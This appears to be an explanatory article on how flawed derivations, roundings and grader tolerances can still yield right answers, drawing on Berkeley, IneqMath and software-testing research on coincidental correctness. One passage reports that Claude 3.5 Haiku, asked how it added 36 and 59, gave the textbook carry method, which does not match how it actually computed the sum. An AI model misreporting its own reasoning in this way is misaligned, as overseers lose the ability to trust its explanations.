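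If p = 1 and y = 1, then x = 1 and the true subtangent is 2. When dy = 0.1, x increases by 1.1² − 1 = 0.21, so y·dx/dy = 0.21/0.1 = 2.1. This is too large by y·dy/p = 0.1 because it uses the line through two points on the curve instead of the tangent. Leaving out dy² reduces dx from 0.21 to 0.2, which makes y·dx/dy exactly 2.

Berkeley kept dx fixed and placed both errors in the divisor. Over a distance of 0.21, the tangent rises by 0.105 and the curve by only 0.1. Dividing by the curve's rise therefore makes the divisor 0.005 too small. But the rule without dy² calculates that rise as 0.105, which is 0.005 too large. His account passes the repair test:

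| Repaired | Calculation | Subtangent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21/0.105 | 2 |
| Only the use of the curve's rise | 0.21/(0.105 + 0.005) | 1.91 |
| Only the rule that drops dy² | 0.21/0.1 | 2.1 |
| Both | 0.21/(0.1 + 0.005) | 2 |

Berkeley concluded that the method arrives "though not at Science, yet at Truth". He also noticed that the errors cancel however large the step is, even if it is a yard long. With dy = 1, for example, dx is 3 and the line through the two points gives 3, but dropping dy² brings the answer back to 2. The errors cancel every time because they have a common cause. Dropping dy² replaces the parabola with its tangent line, which is the line the similar triangles require. Together, the two steps correctly calculate a result about the tangent, although the method describes them wrongly.

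Berkeley used a theorem about tangents to parabolas by the ancient geometer Apollonius to prove that his two errors were equal. Bair, Borovik and colleagues (2022), in *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals*, object that a closely related argument in *The Analyst* is circular, because the theorem already gives the slope. This is a good objection to using Berkeley's argument in place of the calculus, since the argument would work only for curves whose tangents were already known. The objection matters less for his diagnosis that the errors cancel, because a reviewer can use the known answer to explain why a solution came out right.

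Berkeley left it unclear whether he thought of the differences dx and dy as finite or infinitely small, according to a review of *One of Berkeley's arguments on compensating errors in the calculus* (2011). In the numbers above, they are finite.

Limits later removed the need for either mistake. For any nonzero dy, the line through the two points gives (2y² + y·dy)/p, which is 2 + dy in the example. When dy is 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, this value is 2.1, 2.01 and 2.001. The limit is 2 because the value comes within any chosen distance of 2, however small, once dy is close enough to zero. The tangent is the line whose slope is the limit of the slopes of the lines through the two points. This method doesn't treat a line through two points as the tangent, drop dy², or set dy to zero after dividing by it.

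This reply took time to develop. *Servois' 1814 Essay on the Principles of the Differential Calculus*, by Bradley and Petrilli, describes how Colin Maclaurin discussed limits at length in 1742 and Jean le Rond d'Alembert promoted them in the 1750s, but the idea was still informal at the end of the century. Bair and colleagues think Leibniz already had an answer, because he discarded the increment under a stated rule about infinitely close quantities, without claiming that it equalled zero.

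The distinction still matters for marking a model's work. A solution that divides by dy and then sets dy to zero contains an error, even though it reaches the same tangent as an error-free solution that drops dy² because it is taking a limit.

### A single invalid step that happens to be right

A reviewer who finds one error behind a right answer shouldn't assume there is a second, because the first may not affect the quantity asked for. In another solution from Yeadon and colleagues' collection, a model wrongly described a wave passing through a slab of material whose properties changed over time. The mistake affected the wave's phase, but the question asked only for its amplitude.

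An invalid step can also produce the right value by itself. Mang and colleagues illustrate this "numerical coincidence" with the fraction 16/64. Crossing out the 6 in the numerator and denominator gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid because only common factors can be cancelled, and these 6s are digits. Replacing it with a valid step, dividing both numbers by 16, changes no value, so this is another case of weak coincidental correctness.

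Algebra shows how rare the coincidence is. Write the top number as 10a + b and the bottom as 10b + c, where b is the digit to cross out. The result a/c is right only if

$$9ac = b(10a - c)$$

Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. Apart from crossing out final zeros, this trick works for only four two-digit fractions smaller than 1: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Trying it on other numbers therefore exposes the error quickly. For example, crossing out the 3s in 13/34 also leaves 1/4, but 13/34 is about 0.38. Changing the numbers would not expose the pair of errors Berkeley identified, because dropping dy² gives the right tangent at every point of the parabola except its tip, where y is zero and the formula fails.

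## Estimates that round to the exact answer

An approximation can give the exact answer without a second mistake to offset it, because rounding removes the difference. Suppose five people get their hats back at random, and a model is asked in how many ways everyone can get the wrong hat. The model divides 5! = 120 by e (about 2.718), gets 44.15, and rounds to 44, which is correct. The method is sound, but the model doesn't explain why, so the answer looks like a fluke: the question doesn't mention e, and the working doesn't include any counting of hats.

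### When rounding is a valid argument

Adding and subtracting overlaps, as in the divisibility example, gives the exact count:

$$5!\left(1 - \frac{1}{1!} + \frac{1}{2!} - \frac{1}{3!} + \frac{1}{4!} - \frac{1}{5!}\right) = 44$$

Continuing the same sum forever gives 5!/e. The first missing term is 5!/6! = 1/6, and later terms shrink and alternate in sign, so together the missing terms change the total by less than 1/6. The estimate of 44.15 is therefore within 1/6 of the true count, which must be 44 because no other whole number is that close.

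Rounding to the nearest whole number is a valid argument when the solution proves that the exact answer is a whole number and that the estimate is less than 1/2 away from it. A more precise estimate doesn't remove the need to prove that the answer is whole. For example, e^π − π happens to lie near 20 (it is 19.9991 to four decimal places), so a model that calculates it very accurately and then rounds to 20 gets the wrong answer.

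The limit of 1/2 applies to the total error, including any error in the inputs. If the model takes e as 2.7, it gets 120/2.7 = 44.4, which still rounds to the correct count of 44. This can be proved, because the cruder value of e moves the estimate by 0.30 and the formula is off by less than 0.17, so the total stays below 1/2. With six people, the same shortcut gives 720/2.7 = 266.7, which rounds to 267, but the correct count is 265.

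A solution that rounds without proving either condition makes an unproved inference, even if both conditions hold. If the error is too big for the rounding to be safe, a right answer is luck. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model gave a sum as 3.31758 instead of 3.847, an error of 0.53. Dropping the decimals hid the error because both values become 3, but rounding to the nearest whole number would have given 3 instead of 4.

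### Counting the digits of 2^n

A positive whole number between 10^k and 10^(k+1) has k + 1 digits (counting 10^k itself but not 10^(k+1)). To find the number of digits in 2^n, we therefore multiply n by log₁₀(2), drop everything after the decimal point, and add 1. The logarithm is 0.30103 to five places. Suppose a model uses 0.3:

| n | 0.3 × n | n × log₁₀(2) | Digits using 0.3 | True digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
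| 10 | 3.0 | 3.010 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 19.2 | 19.266 | 20 | 20 |
| 93 | 27.9 | 27.996 | 28 | 28 |
| 102 | 30.6 | 30.705 | 31 | 31 |
| 103 | 30.9 | 31.006 | 31 | 32 |
| 104 | 31.2 | 31.307 | 32 | 32 |

The shortcut is right for every n up to 102 and first fails at 103. It works for this long because 0.3 × n is a multiple of 0.1, so it is always at least 0.1 below the next whole number. The shortfall from using 0.3 is about 0.00103 × n, which doesn't reach 0.1 until n = 98. The shortcut then fails at the next exponent for which 0.3 × n ends in .9. These exponents all end in 3, so the next is 103.

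Even then, the shortcut gives the right count again at 104 and a wrong one at 113. It is wrong for only 11 of the exponents from 1 to 200, so a reviewer who tried a few at random would probably find no error. Wrong counts then become more common, and from 971 onwards every count is wrong.

In the repair test, when n = 64, replacing 0.3 with 0.30103 changes 19.2 to 19.266 but leaves the answer at 20, so the approximation is masked. When n = 103, the same repair changes the answer.

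A solution can justify the digit count of 2^64 without knowing log₁₀ 2 accurately. Since 2^10 = 1,024 is more than 1,000, log₁₀ 2 is above 0.3. Since 2^16 = 65,536 is less than 100,000, it is below 5/16 = 0.3125. Multiplying by 64 gives a result between 19.2 and 20, and dropping the decimals and adding 1 gives 20 digits. Because this method drops the decimals instead of rounding to the nearest whole number, an error below 1/2 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct count. The bounds settle the count if no whole number lies between them. For 2^103, the same method gives a range from 30.9 to 32.2, which contains both 31 and 32, so the estimate can't settle the digit count.

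### Rounding in the middle of a solution

Multiplication can magnify a small rounding error made earlier in a derivation. Suppose a model divides 168 sweets among 7 children by writing 1/7 as 0.14. It gets 168 × 0.14 = 23.52, which rounds to the right answer, 24. With 182 sweets it gets 25.48, which rounds to 25, but the right answer is 26. In both cases 0.14 is about 0.00286 too small. Multiplying by 168 makes the error 0.48, which rounding to the nearest whole number corrects, but multiplying by 182 makes it 0.52, which is too large for rounding to correct.

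Whether an estimate rounds to the exact answer depends on its absolute error, so a reviewer can't judge the rounding from the relative error (the error as a fraction of the true value) alone. When the true answer is 5 sweets, a 2% error is 0.1 sweets and the estimate still rounds to 5, but when the true answer is 500, the same relative error is 10 sweets and rounding to the nearest whole number doesn't remove it.

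### Tolerance and sensitivity

With a tolerance, the grader discards the difference instead of the model. Suppose a grader accepts any number within 5% of the reference, and a model takes π as 3 throughout. Whether its answers pass depends on what it does with π:

| Quantity | True value | With π as 3 | Relative error | Passes a 5% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √π | 1.772 | 1.732 | 2.3% | Yes |
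| π | 3.142 | 3 | 4.5% | Yes |
| π² | 9.870 | 9 | 8.8% | No |
| π − 2 | 1.142 | 1 | 12.4% | No |
| e^π | 23.14 | 20.09 | 13.2% | No |

A model could therefore get the area of a circle of radius 1 accepted, but fail on the area inside the circle and outside an inscribed square, which is π − 2. Subtracting the square's area makes the answer much smaller but leaves the absolute error at 0.142, so the relative error grows.

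For a small relative error δ in an input x, the relative error in f(x) is roughly

$$\left|\frac{x\,f'(x)}{f(x)}\right| \cdot |\delta|$$

Numerical analysts call the factor in front of δ the condition number. For x^k it is |k|, so squaring roughly doubles a relative error and taking a square root roughly halves it. For π − 2 it is π/(π − 2), or about 2.75. A reviewer can use the condition number to judge whether a result based on an approximation was likely to round to the exact answer, without redoing the whole solution.

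The grader's tolerance also affects the repair test's labels. A pendulum of length L has period 2π√(L/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a model takes π as 3 and g as 9 for a pendulum 1 metre long. It gets exactly 2 seconds, and the true value is 2.006. Correcting only π gives 2.094, which is 4.4% too high, and correcting only g gives 1.916, which is 4.5% too low. Under a 1% rule the two approximations are compensating errors, because correcting either one alone makes the answer wrong. Under a 5% rule every version passes, and the reviewer would have no reason to suspect cancellation. So a reviewer should run the test with the grader's tolerance but also look at the computed values.

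A tolerance that seems strict can still allow a typical mistake. Gupta and Joshi mention a rule that accepts answers off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more, which is an error of at most 0.01%. Forgetting to add 1 when counting a range that includes both endpoints produces an error of exactly one.

Some graders use judgement instead of a fixed percentage. Yeadon and colleagues accepted a final answer if it matched the reference to the precision that the problem warranted, and they ruled out agreement created by excessive rounding. In their example, an answer of 0.18 doesn't necessarily agree with a reference of 0.175, because 0.175 may itself be a rounded value. If the original was 0.1746, it rounds to 0.17 at two decimal places, not 0.18. A 5% rule would accept 0.18, because it differs from 0.175 by 2.9%.

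At the strict end, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, allow no approximation in the final answer. Their benchmark, IneqMath, has 200 test problems about olympiad-level inequalities. In 96 of them the model has to find the best possible constant, and in the other 104 it has to choose the relation between two expressions, such as ≤ or ≥. The instructions for the final-answer judge, a language model, tell it to accept 1.5 for 3/2, which is the same number, but to reject 6.28318530718 for 2π. (The benchmark's separate arithmetic checker does have a tolerance, of about 0.01.)

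### Recognising a closed form

A ban on decimals stops a model from submitting an estimate, but the model can still turn the estimate into an exact expression. One of the training problems in IneqMath asks for the largest constant C such that, for all real a, b and c,

$$f(a,b) + f(b,c) + f(c,a) \ge C, \quad \text{where } f(x,y) = \sqrt{x^2 + (1-y)^2}$$

The reference solution uses Minkowski's inequality to prove that the left side never falls below 3√2/2. A model could instead try many values on a computer, find a minimum of about 2.1213, and recognise this as 3√2/2. Its final answer would then match the reference exactly, without any tolerance.

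The strength of the evidence from matching decimals depends on how many decimals match and how many expressions the model could have tried. The form π × p/q alone, where p/q is a fraction between 0 and 1 with a denominator of at most 100, gives 3,044 expressions with an average gap of about 0.001. An arbitrary number between 0 and π, given to three decimals, will match about one of them on average, so a match at that precision is almost no evidence. If the number is given to ten decimals, the chance of an accidental match drops to about one in ten million.

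Ten matching decimals are therefore good grounds for believing an answer, at least when the list of candidates is short, but they aren't a proof. The fraction 355/113 agrees with π to six decimals, and it is a different number. Mathematicians often find a formula numerically and then prove it. A solution that stops after the numerical step hasn't proved its answer, even if the answer is almost certainly right. Whether it should lose marks depends on whether the question asked for a derivation.

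### What IneqMath's approximation judge flags

IneqMath also checks the working. A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes the final-answer judge and four step judges, one of which looks for improper numerical approximation. Its instructions are strict:

- It rejects any calculation with approximate values, such as replacing √5 with 2.236 and then adding 3.
- It allows comparisons between simple numbers that a person can easily estimate, such as √2 and 1.5.
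- It rejects approximations of harder numbers, such as √17, even in a comparison.

Sheng and colleagues say the judge tolerates approximations used only as intuition or side remarks. The instructions don't fully reflect this, because they require the judge to reject arithmetic on approximate values whatever its purpose. A model that proves a result exactly and then adds up some decimals as a check could fail.

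The judge can also reject a conclusion that the numbers support. In one example from the paper, a solution considers a triangle with angles of 89°, 45.5° and 45.5°. Using rounded cosines, it calculates a sum of three terms as 114.7 and concludes that the sum is greater than 114. More accurate arithmetic gives 114.63, so the rounding error is about a tenth of the margin above 114. The solution can fairly be criticized for not showing this, but the repair is short. Two of the terms equal 1/cos 89°, the third is positive, and cos 89° is less than 0.0175, so the sum is greater than 2/0.0175, or about 114.3. The approximation judge is therefore stricter than the mathematics requires, because it looks for approximate arithmetic when a valid argument only needs the error to be smaller than the margin.

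The approximation judge agreed with human labels on 96% of 80 solutions. That is impressive, although the researchers also used labelled development solutions to choose the judge's model. Agreement depended heavily on this choice, ranging from 60% with GPT-4.1 mini to 96% with o1 and o3. In one mistake, the judge accepted a solution that gave 1.0845 as its answer in place of 3 × 779^(−1/6). The human reviewer objected to the use of a decimal. The decimal is also wrong, since the expression is about 0.989.

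### How often models approximate

Across the 24 models in the paper's main results, the judge flagged an average of 26.9% of solutions. The rate was 31.2% for problems about relations and 22.1% for problems about constants. This difference makes sense because an estimate can show which of two expressions is larger at a given point but can't by itself produce an exact constant.

The rates behind this average vary widely between models. The judge flagged 79% of the solutions from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two zeros are misleading because the Gemini models were limited to 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per solution, and many of their solutions probably ran out of space. Only 7% of Pro's final answers and 5.5% of Flash's were right. On the public IneqMath leaderboard, a run of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 30,000 tokens got 68% of the answers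 right, and the judge flagged 9% of its solutions.

These rates cover all solutions, including those with wrong answers, so they don't directly show how often a right answer came with a flagged approximation. But they do set limits. If a model gets 146 of 200 answers right and only 40 of its solutions are free of flagged approximations, at least 106 of the right answers must come with one. The same reasoning gives an upper limit when flags are rare. Applied to four runs on the leaderboard, it gives:

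| Model and token limit | Right answers | Solutions with no flagged approximation | Right answers that came with a flagged approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, 40,000 | 73.0% | 20.0% | At least 106 of 146 |
| QwQ-32B, 10,000 | 49.5% | 21.0% | At least 57 of 99 |
| Grok 4, 40,000 | 76.0% | 93.0% | At most 14 of 152 |
| GPT-5, 30,000 | 66.5% | 93.5% | At most 13 of 133 |

DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Grok 4 have similar final-answer scores, but their working differs greatly on this measure. The judge's errors are too rare to explain that gap, but they matter for the last two rows, where the judge flags only 6.5% or 7% of solutions and is wrong about 4% of the time. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's models.

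A flagged approximation may also be unrelated to why an answer is unsupported. In another of the paper's examples, o3-mini had to compare a sum of three fractions with 1, given three positive numbers that add up to 3. It found that the sum is 1 when all three numbers are equal. It then tried 2.5, 0.4 and 0.1, got about 2.774 by adding rounded fractions, and concluded that the sum is always at least 1. The paper's commentary objects to adding rounded values, but the rounding error is only about 0.002 and the total is 1.77 above the threshold. The conclusion is true, but even with exact arithmetic, two examples can't prove a claim about infinitely many cases.

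### Answers that are coarser than the working

Choosing between ≤ and ≥ is much like rounding, because it keeps only the direction of a comparison and discards the exact values. In one example, GPT-4o correctly answered a question that required comparing an expression with 13/3, which is 78/18. Its method was to subtract (1/2)³ from 27/8 and multiply by 4/3, which would have given a lower bound of exactly 13/3. But it calculated (1/2)³ as 1/6 instead of 1/8. It then gave the bound as 79/18, noted that this is greater than 13/3, and chose ≥.

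Sheng and colleagues attribute the flaw to the 1/6 and say that the direction stayed right by coincidence. But the derivation also contains an arithmetic slip, since subtracting 1/6 from 27/8 and multiplying by 4/3 gives 77/18, not 79/18. A lower bound of 77/18 is too weak to show that the expression is at least 78/18, so the first slip alone would have broken the argument, but the second raised the bound above 78/18.

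The solution also contradicts itself. It correctly gives the expression's value as 13/3 when all three variables are 1, but 13/3 is below its claimed minimum of 79/18.

### Two partial results that fix an exact answer

An estimate can be off by much more than 1/2 and still determine a whole number, if the solver knows something else about the number. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses parallel paths of computation to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the sum roughly, another works out its last digit, and the paths then combine to give 95.

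Suppose the rough path places the sum between 88 and 97. Those ten consecutive whole numbers include each last digit exactly once, so knowing that the sum ends in 5 identifies it as 95. With the last digit known, an estimate such as 92 is good enough if it is less than 5 away from the true sum. Ordinary rounding requires an error of less than 1/2, so knowing the last digit makes the permitted error ten times larger.

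The result is exact because the two paths supply different information. The last digit alone leaves 85, 95 and 105 all possible, and the estimate alone leaves ten candidates. If both are right, the correct answer isn't a coincidence, and the approximate path has no error that needs cancelling. If the estimate were too far off, the answer would tend to be wrong by a multiple of 10. If the last-digit path failed, the answer might be close but end in the wrong digit.

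For larger numbers, the rough path has to be more precise in relative terms. The sum of 4,736 and 2,859 is 7,595. An estimate within 50 of the right answer leaves about ten candidates ending in 5. To identify the right one, the estimate would have to be within 5, which is less than 0.07% of the total. Otherwise the solver needs more information, such as the last two digits.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalised helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating it. A helix moves forward as it turns, so a position on it can encode both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits.

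When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written text but had to develop its own way of doing it. The explanation is correct arithmetic and would pass any check of the written steps, but it doesn't describe how the model got 95. A reviewer who finds a wrong sum in a solution therefore can't assume that the cause was a missed carry, even if the model gives that explanation when asked.

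## The probability that a flawed derivation ends on the right number

The usual formula for how often a multi-step solution succeeds leaves out accidental correctness. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), a derivation has N steps, each step fails independently with probability ε, and the answer is right if and only if every step is right. The chance of a right answer is then

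$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

With 10 steps and a 2% error rate per step, the formula gives 81.7%. If we no longer assume that the answer is right only when every step is right, this is just the probability of an error-free derivation, and we have to add the probability that a derivation contains errors and still ends on the right number.

Independence is a fair assumption for some slips. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add two long numbers without showing their working. One common mistake was a wrong carry in a borderline column, where the digits add to 9 and the model carries anyway, or add to 10 and it doesn't. These mistakes behaved largely like independent failures. Another common mistake, shifting one number sideways before adding, depended on the length of the numbers.

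Slips can also cluster. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Models made more new mistakes when the record contained more wrong totals. This effect was largely absent in models that reason at length before answering.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula is too pessimistic for language models, partly because taking the most common answer from several attempts improves accuracy. This improvement is weak evidence against independent errors. Independent errors spread the wrong answers over many values, so the right answer can be the most common one even when most attempts fail.

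### Sign slips

Suppose a derivation multiplies its result by n signs, and the model gets each one wrong with probability p. The final sign is right whenever the number of slips is even. To get the chance of an even number, add the binomial expansions of ((1 − p) + p)^n and ((1 − p) − p)^n, which removes the odd terms, and halve the total. Subtracting the chance of no slips leaves the chance that the model slipped and still got the right sign:

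$$\frac{1+(1-2p)^n}{2} - (1-p)^n$$

For n = 10, this gives:

| Slip chance per step | No slips | Slips that cancel | All right answers | Share of right answers with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81.7% | 1.5% | 83.2% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 20.5% | 55.4% | 37% |

When the error rate p is low, nearly all the cancelling cases have exactly two slips, so their frequency grows roughly with the square of p. As the number of steps n grows, the chance of a right sign falls towards one half, and almost all the derivations that reach the right sign contain slips that cancel.

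The formula assumes that all ten signs belong to one product. If five belong to one term of a sum and five to another, each term normally needs an even number of slips for the errors to cancel. At p = 10%, that reduces the cancelling cases from 20.5% to 9.2%.

The calculation also assumes that slips are independent and that p is the same in every solution. Suppose half the solutions have no sign slips and the other half have a 4% chance of one at each step. The average is still 2%, but the share of cancelling cases rises from 1.5% to 2.6%, because pairs of slips are more common when slips are concentrated in fewer solutions.

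### Slips in a sum

In a sum, the sizes of the slips matter too. Suppose there are two independent slips, each equally likely to be any nonzero whole number from −k to k. Only one of the 2k possible values of the second slip cancels the first, so they cancel with probability 1/(2k). For k = 10 this is 5%.

With ten additions and a 2% slip rate, exactly two slips occur in 1.5% of solutions. If 5% of those pairs cancel, about one solution in 1,300 contains a cancelling pair, compared with one in 65 for sign errors. Three slips add up to zero with probability 3(k − 1)/(8k²), or 3.4% for k = 10, but three slips are much rarer than two.

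Real slips are not spread evenly. If a slip of size d has probability q(d), the chance that two independent slips cancel is

$$\sum_d q(d)\,q(-d)$$

A flawed derivation is more likely to end on the right number when its slips concentrate on a few values in both directions. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on 5,000 sums of seven numbers. Most of the model's errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If slips were always ±1, ±10 or ±100, all equally likely, two slips would cancel one time in 6. Two whole-number slips spread evenly between −100 and 100 would cancel one time in 200.

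Concentration doesn't help if the slips all have the same sign. If a model sometimes leaves out the final +1 in a count but never adds 1 too many, all its slips are −1 and can't cancel in a sum. Errors in the borderline carries that Bie and colleagues describe can go in either direction, so two of them could cancel if they happened in the same decimal place of two different additions.

Two equal and opposite slips cancel only if they also change the answer by the same amount. In the atlas problem, an error of 2 in the cost of all the atlases changes the total by 2, but an error of 2 in the price of one atlas changes it by 12.

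### The effect of difficulty

A reviewer rarely knows the slip rate at each step, but two cruder quantities are enough for an estimate. Let e be the share of derivations with an error that should have made the answer wrong or unsupported, and let m be the share of those that still end on the right answer. If every sound derivation gives the right answer, the share of right answers that are accidentally correct is

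$$\frac{me}{1-e+me}$$

For 10,000 solutions and m = 5%:

| Flawed derivations (e) | Sound and right | Flawed and right | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 50 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 99% | 100 | 495 | 83% |

Between the first row and the third, right answers from flawed derivations become nine times as common, while those from sound derivations fall to a ninth of their earlier share. A model's right answers can therefore include very few accidental ones on an easy test and many on a hard one, even if its errors are no more likely to cancel on the hard test.

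The weak point is the assumption that m stays fixed. In the sign model with n = 10, m rises from 8% when p is 2% to 31% when p is 10%, because a solution with one slip is more likely to have another when p is higher. This strengthens the effect of difficulty. On other problems m could fall with difficulty, for example if the errors become larger and more varied.

The type of answer matters at least as much. If the question is whether to write ≤ or ≥, and a flawed derivation is as good as a coin toss, it ends on the right answer 50% of the time (m = 50%). When only half of all derivations are flawed (e = 50%), a third of the right answers then come from flawed derivations. If the answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers and flawed derivations land on them at random, m is 0.1%, and fewer than 1% of right answers come from flawed derivations even when e is 90%.

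### Recovery in a long chain

Dziri and colleagues model a derivation that applies the same operation again and again, such as processing the next digit in a long multiplication. Let s_n be the chance that the value is right after n steps. A right value becomes wrong with probability ε at each step. A wrong value becomes right again with probability at most c. A value can be right after n steps either because it was right before and stayed right, or because it was wrong before and recovered, so

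$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}) = (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

To solve this, find the value that the right-hand side leaves unchanged. Setting s = (1 − ε − c)s + c gives s = c/(c + ε). Each step then multiplies the distance from that value by at most 1 − ε − c, which is between 0 and 1 as long as c + ε is below 1. Since the first step is right with probability 1 − ε,

$$s_n \le \frac{c}{c+\varepsilon} + (1-\varepsilon-c)^{n-1}\left(1-\varepsilon-\frac{c}{c+\varepsilon}\right)$$

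The second term shrinks to zero as the chain gets longer, so the limiting accuracy is at most c/(c + ε). This is their Proposition 4.2. (The version in the main text of their paper omits the first term on the right, but the proof in the appendix includes it.)

Suppose ε is 2% and the recovery rate is exactly 0.1%:

| Steps | Right answers | Derivations with no error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.8% | 81.7% |
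| 100 | 16.2% | 13.3% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| Limit | 4.8% | 0% |

Recovery from errors accounts for hardly any of the right answers in short derivations but nearly all of them in very long ones, where right answers are rare. Dziri and colleagues use the proposition to argue that models must fail on long problems. It also implies that an auditor should be most suspicious of the few right answers to such problems.

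The sign model is a special case in which c and ε both equal p, because a wrong sign becomes right again exactly when the language model makes another sign error. The limit is therefore one half.

For operations with many possible results, Dziri and colleagues expect c to be much smaller than ε. They estimate it as roughly ε/V if errors spread evenly over V possible values. Dividing by V − 1 is slightly more accurate, because an error can't produce the correct value. The limit then becomes exactly 1/V, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% for a single digit and 0.1% for a three-digit code.

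This estimate covers only recovery by chance. *Fragile Thoughts* found that some models notice a planted mistake and recompute the value, which can make c much larger than ε/V. An openly corrected solution isn't accidentally correct, so we can't infer much about accidental correctness from a high recovery rate unless we know how the recoveries happened.

A right result can also occur without any recovery. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, starts each agent from a point where an error has already occurred. In AppWorld, one of its test environments, agents succeeded in 84 runs, and in 40 of those the original error was still in place. Estimating c from task success alone would count all 84 as recoveries. These are agent tasks, so the proportion may be quite different in mathematics.

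### Collisions

Dziri and colleagues also model a solution that works out n separate parts and then combines them, as the atlas solution does. They assume that the combining step itself is always correct. A solution with a wrong part can then be right only if the wrong set of parts combines to the same result as the right set. They call the chance of this the collision rate. If it is at most c_n, the chance of a right answer is at most

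$$(1-\varepsilon)^n + c_n\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)$$

This has the same form as the estimate for difficulty, with e = 1 − (1 − ε)^n and m replaced by the collision rate.

For multiplying an m-digit number by an n-digit number, they bound the collision rate by 10^m × 0.1^n. The bound is one in a million for a 4-digit number times a 10-digit number. For a 4-digit number times a 2-digit number it is 100, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. With 4-digit by 2-digit multiplication, 82.3% of right answers had an error in the graph, which is too many for collisions to be a likely explanation. In the collision model, the answer follows from the written parts, so the model can't predict restoration errors.

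*Squeeziness* (Clark and Hierons, 2011) describes a program that should add 2 to x but multiplies it by 3 instead, and then takes the remainder after dividing by 4. For x = 3, the intermediate value is 9 instead of 5, but both leave a remainder of 1. For positive whole numbers, the remainder is right when x is odd and wrong when x is even, so the error goes unnoticed half the time. Two whole numbers picked at random would share a remainder only about a quarter of the time.

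### Measuring how much an operation hides

An operation can mask an error only if it turns different inputs into the same output. The domain-to-range ratio measures this crudely, as the number of possible inputs divided by the number of possible outputs. Clark and Hierons propose a finer measure called squeeziness, which is the information that the operation destroys:

$$\text{Sq}(f) = H(\text{input}) - H(\text{output})$$

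H is the entropy in bits. For N equally likely values it is log₂ N, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them.

Taking the absolute value of a whole number from −10 to 10 maps 21 inputs to 11 outputs, a ratio of 1.9. If the inputs are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits. The output has an entropy of 3.44 bits, because 0 has a probability of 1/21 and each of the other ten values has 2/21. The squeeziness is the difference, 0.95 bits, which is slightly less than the 1 bit of information in a sign because 0 has no sign.

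If a whole number from 0 to 99 is truncated to tens, so that 47 becomes 40, there are 100 possible inputs and 10 possible outputs, a ratio of 10. The squeeziness is 6.64 − 3.32 = 3.32 bits, which is the information in the last digit.

Domain-to-range ratio and squeeziness can rank operations differently. In one of Clark and Hierons' examples, the first function sends 7 of 16 inputs to a single output and the other 9 to distinct outputs. The second merges 14 inputs into seven pairs. The second has the higher domain-to-range ratio, 1.78 against 1.6, but the first has the higher squeeziness, 1.23 bits against 0.875. Two random inputs collide 17.5% of the time under the first and 5.8% under the second, so squeeziness gives the better ranking here. In their simulations, the chance of a collision had a correlation above 0.96 with squeeziness and between 0.58 and 0.89 with the ratio.

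Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019), in *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, found that this correlation largely disappears when the functions have input ranges of different sizes. They divide squeeziness by the entropy of the input to correct for this. But the correction makes the measure better at predicting collisions between random inputs, and a slip usually gives a value with a particular relation to the correct one:

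| Operation | Squeeziness | Normalised | Two random inputs collide | A slip of 1 disappears | A sign slip disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, −10 to 10 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 4.8% | Never | Always |
| Truncation to tens, 0 to 99 | 3.32 | 0.50 | 9.1% | 90% | Not applicable |
| Truncation to tens, 0 to 999 | 3.32 | 0.33 | 0.9% | 90% | Not applicable |

Extending the range from 99 to 999 makes random collisions ten times rarer, but truncation still hides nine out of ten slips of 1. Plain squeeziness is the better guide in this comparison for a reviewer worried about small slips. With either version, the reviewer still needs to know which errors are likely, because truncation never hides a slip of 10 and the absolute value never hides a slip of 1.

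### What software studies have measured

Software testers can measure masking directly by running a faulty program alongside its corrected version and counting the tests that pass even though the faulty program's state became wrong. Such passes are called strong coincidental correctness.

Abou Assi and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Masri and others of 148 versions of ten Java programs in which researchers had planted faults. Of 19,873 tests, 3,120 (15.7%) were strongly coincidentally correct. The share varied widely between versions. In 41 versions no tests were of this kind, while in one version 3,133 of 3,155 were.

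Abou Assi and colleagues then examined Defects4J, a collection of 395 real faults from six Java projects. They counted 930 failing tests and 35,466 strongly coincidentally correct ones, which pass even though the fault has made the program's state wrong. That is a ratio of 38.1 to 1, so tests with a wrong state still passed about 97% of the time. Without the Closure compiler project, which dominates the total, the ratio falls to 7.2 to 1 and the pass rate to about 88%. Strongly coincidentally correct tests make up only 2.3% of all tests, because most tests never run the faulty method, but they make up 30% of the tests that do.

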